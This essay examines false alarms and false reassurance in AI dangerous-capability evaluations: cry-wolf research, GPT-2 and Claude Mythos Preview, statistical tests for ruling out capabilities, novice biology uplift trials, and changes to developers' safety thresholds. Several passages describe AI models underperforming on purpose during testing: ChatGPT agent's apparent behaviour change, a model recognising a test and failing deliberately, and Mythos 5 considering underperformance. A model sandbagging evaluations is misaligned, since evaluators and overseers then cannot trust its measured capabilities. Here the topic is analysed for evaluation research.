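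Automated alarms can lose their value in the same way. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an early warning sound that was only 80% reliable helped people find road hazards about 0.4 seconds faster. When the errors included false alarms, the sounds gave no benefit at any level of reliability. LeClerc's review includes studies in which people responded more slowly to less reliable alarms and drivers complied more with systems that had fewer false alarms.

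Some people also respond to about the share of alarms they expect to be true. If 30% of alarms are true and people respond to a random 30% of all alarms, they ignore about 70% of the real dangers. If ignoring a real danger is 100 times as bad as responding to a false alarm, they should respond to every alarm.

### From tornadoes to AI models

The experiments support a cry-wolf effect when people get many alarms and soon learn which were false. The evidence from real tornadoes is mixed. Findings about AI models are rare and hard to check, so neither body of evidence helps much in estimating the size of the effect for them.

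People usually know by the next morning whether a tornado arrived, but they may never learn whether a model had a dangerous capability. An honest mistake may therefore do no damage to the developer's reputation. However, people may also treat a year without incident as proof that the developer was wrong to raise the alarm.

Weather forecasters also have little to gain from frightening people, whereas an AI company that calls its model dangerous is telling customers and investors that the model is powerful. Listeners therefore have a reason to doubt the warning even before any false alarm. This doubt could weaken or strengthen the cry-wolf effect. A company that nobody believes has little credibility to lose, but people who already suspect a sales pitch may take one false alarm as proof that they were right.

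The credibility lost to a false alarm may also depend on the audience. A developer can add safeguards to its own model even if the public doesn't believe its finding, but it needs customers to tolerate them and may need governments or other companies to act. Unlike a family deciding whether to go down to the basement, these audiences can read a technical report or commission their own tests. They might therefore forgive a well-explained mistake more easily than the public would, though none of these studies tested that.

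### Are 99 false alarms worth it?

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, argues that people are much too afraid of crying wolf. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as responding to a false alarm, then by the break-even rule the villagers should respond as long as at least one alarm in a hundred is real.

Grace worries that people who see real risks from AI stay silent because they think they will get only one chance to raise an alarm. If everyone waits for undeniable evidence, a warning may come too late to be useful.

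The people who hear an alarm may have different stakes from the person who raises it. Suppose a shepherd loses 100 units if a wolf eats the flock, but the neighbours, who don't own the sheep, lose only 10. They also lose 1 unit each time they run up the hill. The shepherd wants them to come if the chance of a wolf is above 1%, but they should come only if it is above 10%. If the shepherd calls them at every 2% chance, they will sensibly stop coming, even when there is a wolf. They may still think the shepherd is completely honest, but answering the calls isn't worth it for them.

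AI developers face a serious problem because the people a restriction burdens are often not the people it protects. A biologist who loses access to a model may get only a tiny share of the benefit from preventing an attack. The restriction may still be right for society as a whole, but a developer can't count on everyone to cooperate just because it does more good than harm overall.

The shepherd could call out the probability of a wolf instead of just "wolf". The neighbours could then ignore a 2% warning and still come for a 30% one. This fits the experiments, where people made better use of forecasts that included probabilities. Giving probabilities works only if the shepherd is honest, because a shepherd who wants help at 2% has a reason to say 30%.

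Grace proposes keeping detailed records of people's predictions and scoring them. Scoring warnings about unlikely events takes a long time. If someone correctly gives a 1% chance each time, there is a 37% chance that 100 warnings in a row will be false alarms, and about a 5% chance that 300 will be. If the warnings give a 30% chance, nine false alarms in a row would already be suspicious, because the probability of that is only 4%. Developers release too few models for anyone to check a string of 1% warnings this way, but outsiders could combine those warnings with the developer's forecasts of ordinary test results, which can be checked much sooner.

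### Putting a price on credibility

Suppose that a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 100, so *R* is 100 and *p** is 0.99%. Now suppose that a false alarm also reduces the chance that people will respond to a later true alarm by 5 percentage points, and that there is a 20% chance of such an alarm. The expected extra cost is

0.05 × 0.20 × 100 = 1.

The loss from a false alarm is now 2 units instead of 1, so *R* falls to 50 and *p** rises to 1.96%. More generally, if the response falls by a share *d* and the chance of a later true alarm is *q*, the loss is 1 + 100*dq*. The table keeps *q* at 20%.

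| Fall in response to a later true alarm | Total cost of a false alarm | Cost ratio | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 0.99% |
| 1 point | 1.2 | 83 | 1.19% |
| 5 points | 2 | 50 | 1.96% |
| 20 points | 5 | 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 points | 21 | 4.8 | 17% |

Concern about credibility can settle close cases, but it is a poor reason to dismiss strong evidence. In the running example, a clean test result left a 1.16% chance that the model was capable, and even a one-point fall in response is just enough to favour leaving the safeguards off. After a positive result, the chance was 30%, and the developer should add safeguards in every row of the table. That holds even if a single false alarm guaranteed that everyone would ignore the next true one.

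Five points is only an illustration, but it can be roughly checked against the tornado interviews. Suppose a county has had 12 warnings and nine were false. One more false alarm raises the ratio from 75% to 77%, which by the estimate from Trainor and colleagues would lower the response by about one point, from 50% to 49%. With only four warnings, two of them false, another false alarm would raise the ratio from 50% to 60% and lower the response by about five points. So a false alarm may do more damage when alarms are rare, as they are for AI. This extrapolates far beyond the tornado data, and it assumes that false alarms caused the difference between counties.

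The chance of a later true alarm matters just as much. If people expected two true alarms in the coming years, and the five-point fall lasted through both, the extra loss would be 10 units and *p** would be 9.9%. The extra loss would be smaller if people forgot the false alarm before the next true one, or if the first true alarm restored their trust.

Misses damage credibility too, but including this changes *R* less than including the damage from false alarms. In this example, lost credibility can cost at most 20 units, which happens if everyone ignores the later alarm. Adding that to the cost of a miss raises it by a fifth, from 100 to 120, whereas one extra unit doubles the cost of a false alarm. If a false alarm costs 2, *R* rises only from 50 to 60.

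A false alarm damages a developer's credibility only if people hear about it and come to believe that it was false. A developer therefore risks much more credibility by holding a press conference about its dangerous new model than by quietly adding a filter that most users never notice.

### GPT-2

OpenAI faced an early accusation of this kind over GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text for its time. In February 2019 the company announced the model but released only a much smaller version, because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam or messages impersonating others. OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, but many headlines simply called the model too dangerous to release.

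Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. They also objected that withholding the model kept other researchers from checking the company's claims, while a determined group could still build its own version. Two researchers from Brown University built one within months.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages, ending with the full model in November 2019. By then, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but outside researchers had found some grounds for concern. Readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, and a team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda.

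OpenAI was therefore right about what the model could do, but it probably overestimated the harm. The lack of visible misuse before the full release in November is weak evidence of this, because few people had the full model. The period after the release is better evidence, because anyone could download GPT-2 and no major disinformation campaign is publicly known to have depended on it. Later models made fake text much easier to produce and more convincing, but that doesn't show GPT-2 was dangerous.

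OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model was probably unnecessary, but it did little harm because researchers waited only nine months and had smaller versions in the meantime. The accusation of crying wolf fits the headlines better than the announcement, in which OpenAI warned about possible misuse and said it was unsure.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. The company said the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself. Anthropic gave access to a small group of organizations that maintain important software, for defensive work only. According to a footnote in the model's system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks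 remained low.

Thomas Friedman wrote in the New York Times that if a tool like Claude Mythos became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organization would be able to hack any major infrastructure system. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded that there was not yet evidence of a significant change. He pointed out that language models had been exploiting known flaws since 2024, and that Anthropic had already reported more than 500 serious unknown flaws found by its previous model, Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity test, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6, a gain Newport considered solid but incremental.

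Newport was right that the ability was not new, but the test scores are harder to interpret. The same change can be described as an increase of 16.5 points, which sounds modest, or as a near halving of the failure rate, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Neither figure measures how much more damage an attacker could do, because one extra success on a hard task may matter more than many on easy ones.

Newport's other main argument was that small, cheap models could find the same flaws. A reader objected in the comments that the security company Aisle, which ran the tests, had given these models the faulty piece of code directly, often with hints. Aisle had acknowledged this in its report. Mythos Preview had to find the flaws in much larger programs. The result would also mean little if the small models reported flaws in sound code just as readily, so testers would need to measure their specificity as well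 as their sensitivity.

But the critics had good reason to ask for more evidence. Only about six of the system card's more than 200 pages covered cybersecurity. Most people couldn't try the model, so they had to rely on a company with a commercial interest in making it sound impressive. One security researcher pointed out that the model's best-known attack on Firefox worked only with some common protections turned off.

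Independent tests supported the claim that Mythos Preview was a real advance. In AISI's April tests, it became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. That falls far short of being able to hack any infrastructure system, so the result supported Anthropic's claim much better than Friedman's. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest network. This shows that the worry about where the technology was heading was justified, but not that Mythos Preview could have done the same.

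On the evidence so far, the warning about the capability was not a false alarm. It is less clear whether Anthropic needed to withhold the model. Outsiders can't observe what attackers would have done with it, and each flaw the partners fixed removed some of the danger. Two months later the company released a stronger model to the public with safeguards, so it evidently didn't think a powerful hacking model had to stay private forever.

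### Has trust fallen?

People often talk about lost trust in warnings about AI, but few have measured it. At a New York Times event in late 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount predictions of disaster because new systems kept coming out without ending the world. Newport recommends almost entirely discounting what AI companies say until someone has independently verified it. One reader who works in IT wrote that several coworkers had asked about Anthropic's claims, and that the article gave them a useful answer.

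These are signs of scepticism, but they don't show that earlier false alarms caused it. Newport mainly complained about companies that promote their own products, which would be a reason for doubt even without any earlier false alarms. To find a cry-wolf effect, researchers would need to ask the same people about a new warning before and after an earlier one proved false, or compare people who had heard about the false alarm with people who hadn't. No such study of GPT-2 or Mythos Preview seems to exist.

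US officials, however, showed no sign that the dispute over Mythos Preview had made them less responsive to warnings. Two months after the model was announced, the government imposed export controls on its successors within a day of hearing about a possible failure of their safeguards.

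## Whether danger must be shown or ruled out

Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has a dangerous capability, so a developer needs a rule for doubtful cases. A rule-out standard requires safeguards unless the developer has shown that the capability is absent. A rule-in standard requires them only once the developer has shown that it is present. When the evidence is weak, a rule-out standard leads to false alarms and a rule-in standard to false reassurance.

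Suppose, as in the running example, that 50 of 1,000 models have the capability, and that the developer treats a claim as shown once it is 98% sure. Before testing, it is only 95% sure that any given model is harmless. It would therefore put safeguards on all 1,000 models under the rule-out standard, including the 950 harmless ones, but on none under the rule-in standard, leaving the 50 dangerous models without safeguards.

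The test from the running example helps only the developer with the rule-out standard. A model with a clean result has an almost 99% chance of being harmless, so the developer clears the 865 models that get one. This cuts false alarms from 950 to 95 but adds 10 misses. Under the rule-in standard the test changes nothing, because even a model that tests positive has only a 30% chance of being capable.

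Each standard suits a particular ratio of harm between the two errors. Adding safeguards at a 2% chance of danger makes sense if a miss does 49 times as much harm as a false alarm. Waiting for a 98% chance makes sense if that ratio is reversed, which is hard to believe for catastrophic weapons. Yet a developer that leaves safeguards off because a study "found no significant evidence" of danger is applying nearly the 98% standard, perhaps without meaning to.

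### What a run of failures proves

A developer trying to rule out a capability usually has a list of failed attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *x* on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *x*)ⁿ.

After 100 failures and no successes, the 95% upper bound on *x* is about 3%. A model with a 3% success rate would fail 100 times in a row only about 5% of the time, and a model with a higher rate would do so less often. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same bound. Kaur credits the general result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983. The probability that the true rate is below 3% also depends on how likely the capability seemed before the test, so it may not be 95%.

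Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes 299 attempts without a success. If graders miss 40% of real successes, a model with a 1% success rate will appear to succeed only 0.6% of the time, and the developer needs 498 attempts without a recorded success.

| Success rate to rule out | Clean attempts needed, perfect grading | Clean attempts needed, graders miss 40% of successes |
|---|---|---|
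| 10% | 29 | 49 |
| 3% | 99 | 165 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

A developer that doesn't know about the harsh grading would stop after 299 trials. It would believe that a model with a 1% success rate had a 5% chance of going undetected, when the real chance was 17%.

Whether a 1% success rate matters depends on the task. An attacker who can make 100 attempts with a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success. For hacking, one success may be all the attacker needs, since it is usually obvious when an attack has worked. But someone with 100 written laboratory protocols, one of which is correct, can't tell which one it is without trying them.

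Requiring zero successes also causes false alarms. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 26% chance of at least one success in 299, so it would often fail the test even though its success rate is a tenth of the 1% limit. The developer could instead run 473 attempts and allow one success. A model with a 1% success rate would still have only a 5% chance of passing, but the safer model's chance of failing would drop to 8%.

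All of this assumes that the threshold is about how often a model succeeds. If it is about whether the model can do the task at all, one confirmed success proves that it can, and no number of failures can rule that out. Kaur shows how much this distinction matters with a test of 520 prompts, meant to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time from one that does so 0.5% of the time. A 1% rate would produce about five harmful answers, so a single harmful answer is evidence for the lower rate, and none at all would be stronger evidence for it.

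### Assumptions behind the numbers

The attempts have to be independent. If a developer writes 300 prompts by varying 30 templates, and the model does equally well on every version of a template, the test amounts to only 30 independent attempts. The upper bound after a clean run is then 9.5% instead of 1%.

The tasks also have to resemble what an attacker would do, and the testers have to get as much out of the model as an attacker could. In July 2025, OpenAI was about to release ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out long tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how the model's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, was testing it. The model began to answer after about 15 seconds instead of searching and reasoning at length, and it scored below an older model on some biology questions. Those low scores are weak evidence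 that the finished product lacked the ability.

The calculation also assumes that the model is trying to succeed. If a capable model recognises a test and decides to fail every task, the developer learns nothing new from further attempts. Kaur treats this as a bottleneck that limits how much any combination of tests can reveal. If a capable model has a 10% chance of doing this, it has at least a 10% chance of a clean result, however many attempts the developer makes. Testing then can't lower a starting estimate of a 5% probability of danger below about 0.5%. That is low enough to leave safeguards off if *R* is 100, but not if *R* is 1,000.

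Anthropic saw hints of this in its tests of Claude Mythos 5. Even the version without refusal training considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

### Claims of absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML machine-learning conference, 2026) argues that evaluators readily show that a model can do something but rarely give rigorous evidence that it can't. It treats absence as a claim to test, where the evaluator sets a limit on the success rate, counts the successes in a given number of independent attempts, and tests whether the true rate is below the limit. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published data and found that several widely cited reports of absence had too few trials to support the accompanying policy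 claims.

In a test of 50 attempts, a model with a 1% success rate would have a 61% chance of failing every attempt.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose sequential testing, in which the evaluator weighs the evidence after every attempt and stops as soon as it is strong enough either way. When the capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average than tests that run longer than 299 attempts and tolerate a few successes. It can't reduce the 299 clean attempts themselves, because a model with a 1% success rate would fail every attempt in any shorter run more than 5% of the time.

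Studies of uplift need a different test, because they compare people who have a model with people who don't. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that behavioural science usually puts avoiding false alarms first, but these studies should put avoiding missed dangers first, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They want each study to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold improvement. If a study finds no significant difference, they want an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any effect beyond a limit set in advance.

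Their proposal is more cautious than common practice but doesn't strongly favour safety. With the conventional 5% limit on false positives and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a miss is four times as likely as a false alarm. Raising the 80% to 95% makes the two equally likely. If a miss were 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, a developer might well accept many more false alarms to make misses rarer still.

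Strict corrections for testing many capabilities at once reduce false reassurance when an evaluator claims that capabilities are absent, but increase it when the evaluator is looking for signs of uplift. Two papers that seem to disagree about these corrections therefore both give advice that reduces false reassurance. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive corrections that make it harder to claim that a capability is absent. An evaluator who declares ten capabilities absent, with a 5% chance of error on each, has up to a 40% chance of missing at least one if the errors are independent. Cutting the chance of error to 0.5% each would take 528 clean attempts per capability instead of 299. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that strict corrections can hide real risks. This applies when an evaluator is looking for signs of uplift, because a strict correction then makes false alarms less likely but misses more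 likely.

### Novices in the laboratory

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether such a model could help a beginner in a real laboratory.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with the 153-person trial that CSIS cites. From June to August 2025, people with little laboratory experience worked alone, over 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. They told participants the goals but not the methods, and the people who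 judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. It also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

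Two developers could agree about every number in this trial and still make different decisions about safeguards. A developer with a rule-in standard could leave them off, because the trial didn't establish any uplift. A developer with a rule-out standard would add them if a doubling would be dangerous, because the trial didn't rule one out.

If only a fivefold improvement would be dangerous, as in the example from Vaccaro and colleagues, even the rule-out standard might allow the developer to clear these models. By a rough calculation, a trial needs only about 90 people to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold rise from 6.6%, but nearly 900 to detect a doubling. Whether 153 people were enough therefore depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a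 fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, a fivefold limit is lenient, because smaller improvements could also raise that risk substantially.

The models in the trial are also out of date. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks from a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original study counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that hands-on skill was the obstacle. But many had also requested wrong pieces. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so 41% of the people who had a chance succeeded.

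Bad advice from the models is therefore partly to blame, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% may overstate the novices' skill, since people who chose the right pieces may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, the result makes it harder to treat manual skill as a barrier that better models can't lower.

Developers still rely on trials that involve no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Plans written with the company's new model, Beam, scored lower than plans written with an existing model, Kimi K3. This is some evidence that Beam would add little to the existing danger, but the sample was small, so plans written with Beam could still score higher in general, and nobody tested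 whether the plans would work. Reflection says its own laboratory trials, meant for more capable models, are at an early stage.

### How developers acted when they weren't sure

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy had a rule-out standard. Stronger safeguards applied if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the safeguards, and it applied them. It ruled out the need for the next level of protection. It also said it would keep testing the model and might remove the new safeguards if they proved unnecessary.

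The laboratory trial began a month later, and participants could use Opus 4 among other models. The trial was the closest thing to an outside check on Anthropic's precaution, but it couldn't show whether the precaution had been needed, because participants could switch freely between companies' models and the results didn't rule out a doubling of success.

OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025. The threshold was the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could do this but had chosen a "precautionary approach". Seven experts saw substantial potential for the model to help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5 in August.

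OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold. Each recent improvement looked minor, but together they could push a model over it. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the one before it. Ten improvements of 10% compound to a factor of about 2.6, and a developer looking for one large jump would never find it.

By June 2026, Anthropic no longer treated the lower biology threshold as a close question. In its report on Mythos 5, the company said it would class the model as having reached that threshold "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". In July, it also treated Claude Opus 5 as having the capability. In August, OpenAI reasoned similarly about hacking, saying it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra.

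These decisions all led to stronger safeguards, but only some followed from a rule. Anthropic's 2025 policy required stronger safeguards unless the company could rule the danger out. OpenAI described its precaution as a choice, which leaves it freer to choose differently next time. Outsiders can hold a company to a standard of proof only if the company has committed to one.

### One missing step

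Anthropic calls its higher biology threshold CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use the model to do everything from designing a new weapon to deploying it, without recruiting a world-class specialist.

A threshold defined by building a complete weapon may favour the answer "not crossed". A developer can't responsibly build the weapon to find out, so it needs good evidence about every step to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It can deny this if there is just one step at which the model probably fails. Suppose a weapon takes six steps, and the developer is 90% sure that the model can handle each one. If these judgements are independent, the developer is only 53% sure that the model can handle all six. To be 95% sure about all six, it would have to be more than 99% sure about each.

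This imbalance is sometimes justified. If a weapon requires every step and a model fails at one that nobody else can supply, the model can't enable anyone to make the weapon. The imbalance is harder to justify when the step is untested, or when the people using the model could do that step themselves.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said this judgement was "much less clear" than for earlier models and that the model was near the threshold.

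The strongest evidence that the model had crossed the threshold came from an exercise in protecting crops against an engineered disease. Six biologists each worked with an expert in using AI models. Three were generalists and three were plant-disease specialists, two of them world-leading. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the teams' plans, which took 16 hours with the model, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

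This suggests that the model can make up for missing specialist knowledge, but there were only six teams. If generalists and specialists were equally good with the model, generalists would take the top two places a fifth of the time by chance. All the teams had the model, so the exercise also didn't measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

On the other side, Anthropic gave most weight to the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic judgement. The model extended published work well but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new. It carried out plans even after noticing flaws in them. In a separate exercise, five teams used it to develop catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had at least one critical gap.

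The model's poor ideas are a fair reason to conclude that it did not meet the threshold as written, since a world-class specialist is valuable partly for original ideas, but they are a weaker reason to think it is safe. Anthropic noted that participants had to use their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation, and a well-resourced team is likely to have people who can do that. The company also expected Mythos 5 to speed up expert teams and materially increase their chances of success.

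Anthropic also listed a limitation of its own testing. It could not check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, and it said this added to the reasons for concluding that the model had not crossed the threshold. Under a rule-out standard, an untested design can't help to clear a model. Anthropic therefore seems to have applied something closer to a rule-in standard to CB-2, while applying a rule-out standard to the lower threshold in the same report. It may have had good reasons, since it had seen models do worse in real work than in tests, and stronger safeguards can cost more. But it didn't explain the difference in terms of the harm each error would do.

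The CB-2 finding supports the argument about missing steps, though this doesn't show that the finding was wrong. The finding also affected safeguards less than one might expect, since Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with biology anyway. It matters more for theft, because classifiers don't protect a stolen model. Anthropic kept its existing security and conceded that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting the model without its safeguards.

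In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards. A developer could rely less on such all-or-nothing judgements by setting warning levels for partial progress.

### When every model sets off the alarm

A rule-out standard has the opposite weakness. Once models pass all the quick tests, a developer can't rule out danger for any of them, so safeguards apply to all of them and the threshold no longer distinguishes between them.

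Anthropic (2026) described this problem when it announced a new version of its policy in February. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that their risks were low. But passing those tests wasn't strong evidence that the risks were high. The company called this the "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. In the 2025 trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model before the participants had finished.

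In the running example, the developer learns little from a test like this. Suppose the quick tests flag every capable model and 95% of the others. A positive result then raises the probability of the capability from 5% to only 5.2%. The developer could safely clear a model that the tests didn't flag, but they would flag almost every new model.

This matters most when a developer wants others to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to take precautions, but it found that its own uncertainty made a weak case. Being unable to rule out a danger is a good reason for a company to protect its own model, but a government that hears this about every model can't tell which one should worry it most.

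This objection is much weaker when applied to the safeguards themselves. If *R* is 100 and every model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, putting safeguards on all of them has a lower expected loss than putting them on none, even though 95% don't need them, so a rule that always requires safeguards can still be right. The priority is then to make the safeguards less burdensome, as Anthropic did with its narrower biology classifier.

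Still, permanent safeguards can leave false alarms undiscovered. Anthropic says that when it already has the necessary protections, it may go into less detail about whether a model has crossed the threshold, because less depends on the answer. That is a sensible use of testers' time if the safeguards impose little burden. If they impose a heavy burden, somebody should keep checking whether they are needed. Under a rule-out standard, the developer has a reason to check only if it believes better evidence could still show that the model is below the threshold.

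## Pressure to raise thresholds

If tests flag every new model, the developer can keep the safeguards on, build better tests, or change its policy. Changing the policy is often the cheapest option. It may also be the right one, because a threshold set years in advance can easily be too low. But a developer that wants to avoid expensive safeguards can give the same reasons as one that is correcting a real mistake.

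### Where the pressure comes from

Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have led to very costly protections or even a pause. As GovAI explains, this gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. It had the same incentive to rewrite the threshold. A company can see the revenue it loses to safeguards each week, but it never sees the attacks they prevented.

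A single company may be unable to provide some protections. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found it "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable state attackers. Anthropic could have defined its higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. A developer that can't meet its own requirement has to stop, break the rule or rewrite it.

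Competition adds to the pressure to raise thresholds. In the earlier example of an imaginary hacking model, safeguards that cost $3 million prevented $30 million of damage, so *p** was 10%. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards and most attackers switch to it. If the first developer's safeguards now prevent 6% of the damage instead of 60%, the avoidable loss falls to $3 million and *p** rises to 100%. Dropping the safeguards then makes sense for that developer. But if all developers reason this way, one careless release can lead them all to drop their safeguards, and none would then gain much by being the first to restore them.

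Public doubt about earlier warnings also makes a strict threshold harder to defend. However, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI cited a proven false alarm to justify the revisions described below. The pressure seems to come from suspected false alarms and the expected burden of future findings.

### Four changes that look alike

A developer raises a threshold if it requires more of the same ability before safeguards apply, and redefines the threshold if it starts to measure a different ability. Anthropic has done both, and has also made two kinds of change that leave the threshold alone: demanding more evidence that a model has reached it, and weakening the safeguards that follow.

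| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Raising the threshold | In February 2026, the lowest threshold for AI research went from replacing an entry-level researcher to doubling the pace of AI progress |
| Redefining it | In May 2026, the higher biology threshold went from helping expert-backed teams to replacing scarce specialists |
| Demanding more evidence | In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the rule that a model counts as over a threshold unless the company can show otherwise |
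| Weakening the safeguards | In October 2024, the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously began to trigger more testing instead of stronger safeguards |

All four can lead to fewer restrictions, but they affect a developer's record differently. In the running example, 50 of 1,000 models have the capability and the test misses 10 of them. If the developer demands more evidence by using the higher pass mark, the test misses 18, and anyone who later learns which models have the capability can count eight more errors. If the developer instead raises the threshold so that 20 of the 50 models no longer count as capable, clearing those 20 becomes correct by definition. This can improve the developer's record without making anyone safer, because the models can still do everything they could before.

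### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt autonomously. In October 2024 the company made this ability a "checkpoint" for further testing instead. Anthropic said it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought this level of ability needed the stronger safeguards. The update was also stricter in some ways, since it added a threshold for AI research and required the company to argue that each model was far enough below its thresholds.

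Anthropic also relaxed two testing rules that it had recently failed to meet. It disclosed at the time that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that, in one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the required safety buffer. The new policy extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the specific buffer. Anthropic said that the short interval forced teams to test often instead of thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and a three-day delay is a weak motive for relaxing a rule, although changing a rule just after failing to meet it looks bad.

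In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a safeguard without changing its thresholds. Its stronger security standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it was meant to stop, and the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at the first biology threshold was large numbers of people getting unguarded access, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It also argued that few employees would be able to steal the model. The first argument is weaker for an insider who publishes the stolen weights, since that would also give large numbers of people access. The change took effect on 14 May, and Anthropic first applied the standard to a model later that month.

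Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a much larger change. In the 2025 policy, Anthropic anticipated a new, stronger tier of safeguards for the higher biology threshold. It now plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, and it lists security against state-level thieves as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped the rule-out standard. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, discussing whether it believes it has crossed a threshold.

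Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The 2025 policy started from strong safeguards, but a footnote already let the company lower them if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. As GovAI's researchers point out, Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

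The researchers worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They still preferred an honest policy to promises the company wouldn't keep, and they valued the new reports. They also noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy without explaining why, which has the same effect as raising the thresholds for those risks too high for any model to reach.

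### Rewording since February 2026

Anthropic changed the higher biology threshold again in May 2026. Under the February wording, a model reached it if it significantly helped threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. The new wording is harder to meet because a model has to replace scarce world-class specialists, but easier to meet because the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19. Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern".

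Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing specialists is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. The new wording took effect two weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and concluded that the underlying model, Mythos 5, had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic expected Mythos 5 to materially increase expert teams' chances of success, which sounds close to the help described in February. The higher bar for damage might still have kept Mythos 5 below the old threshold. Assessing it against both wordings would have settled this.

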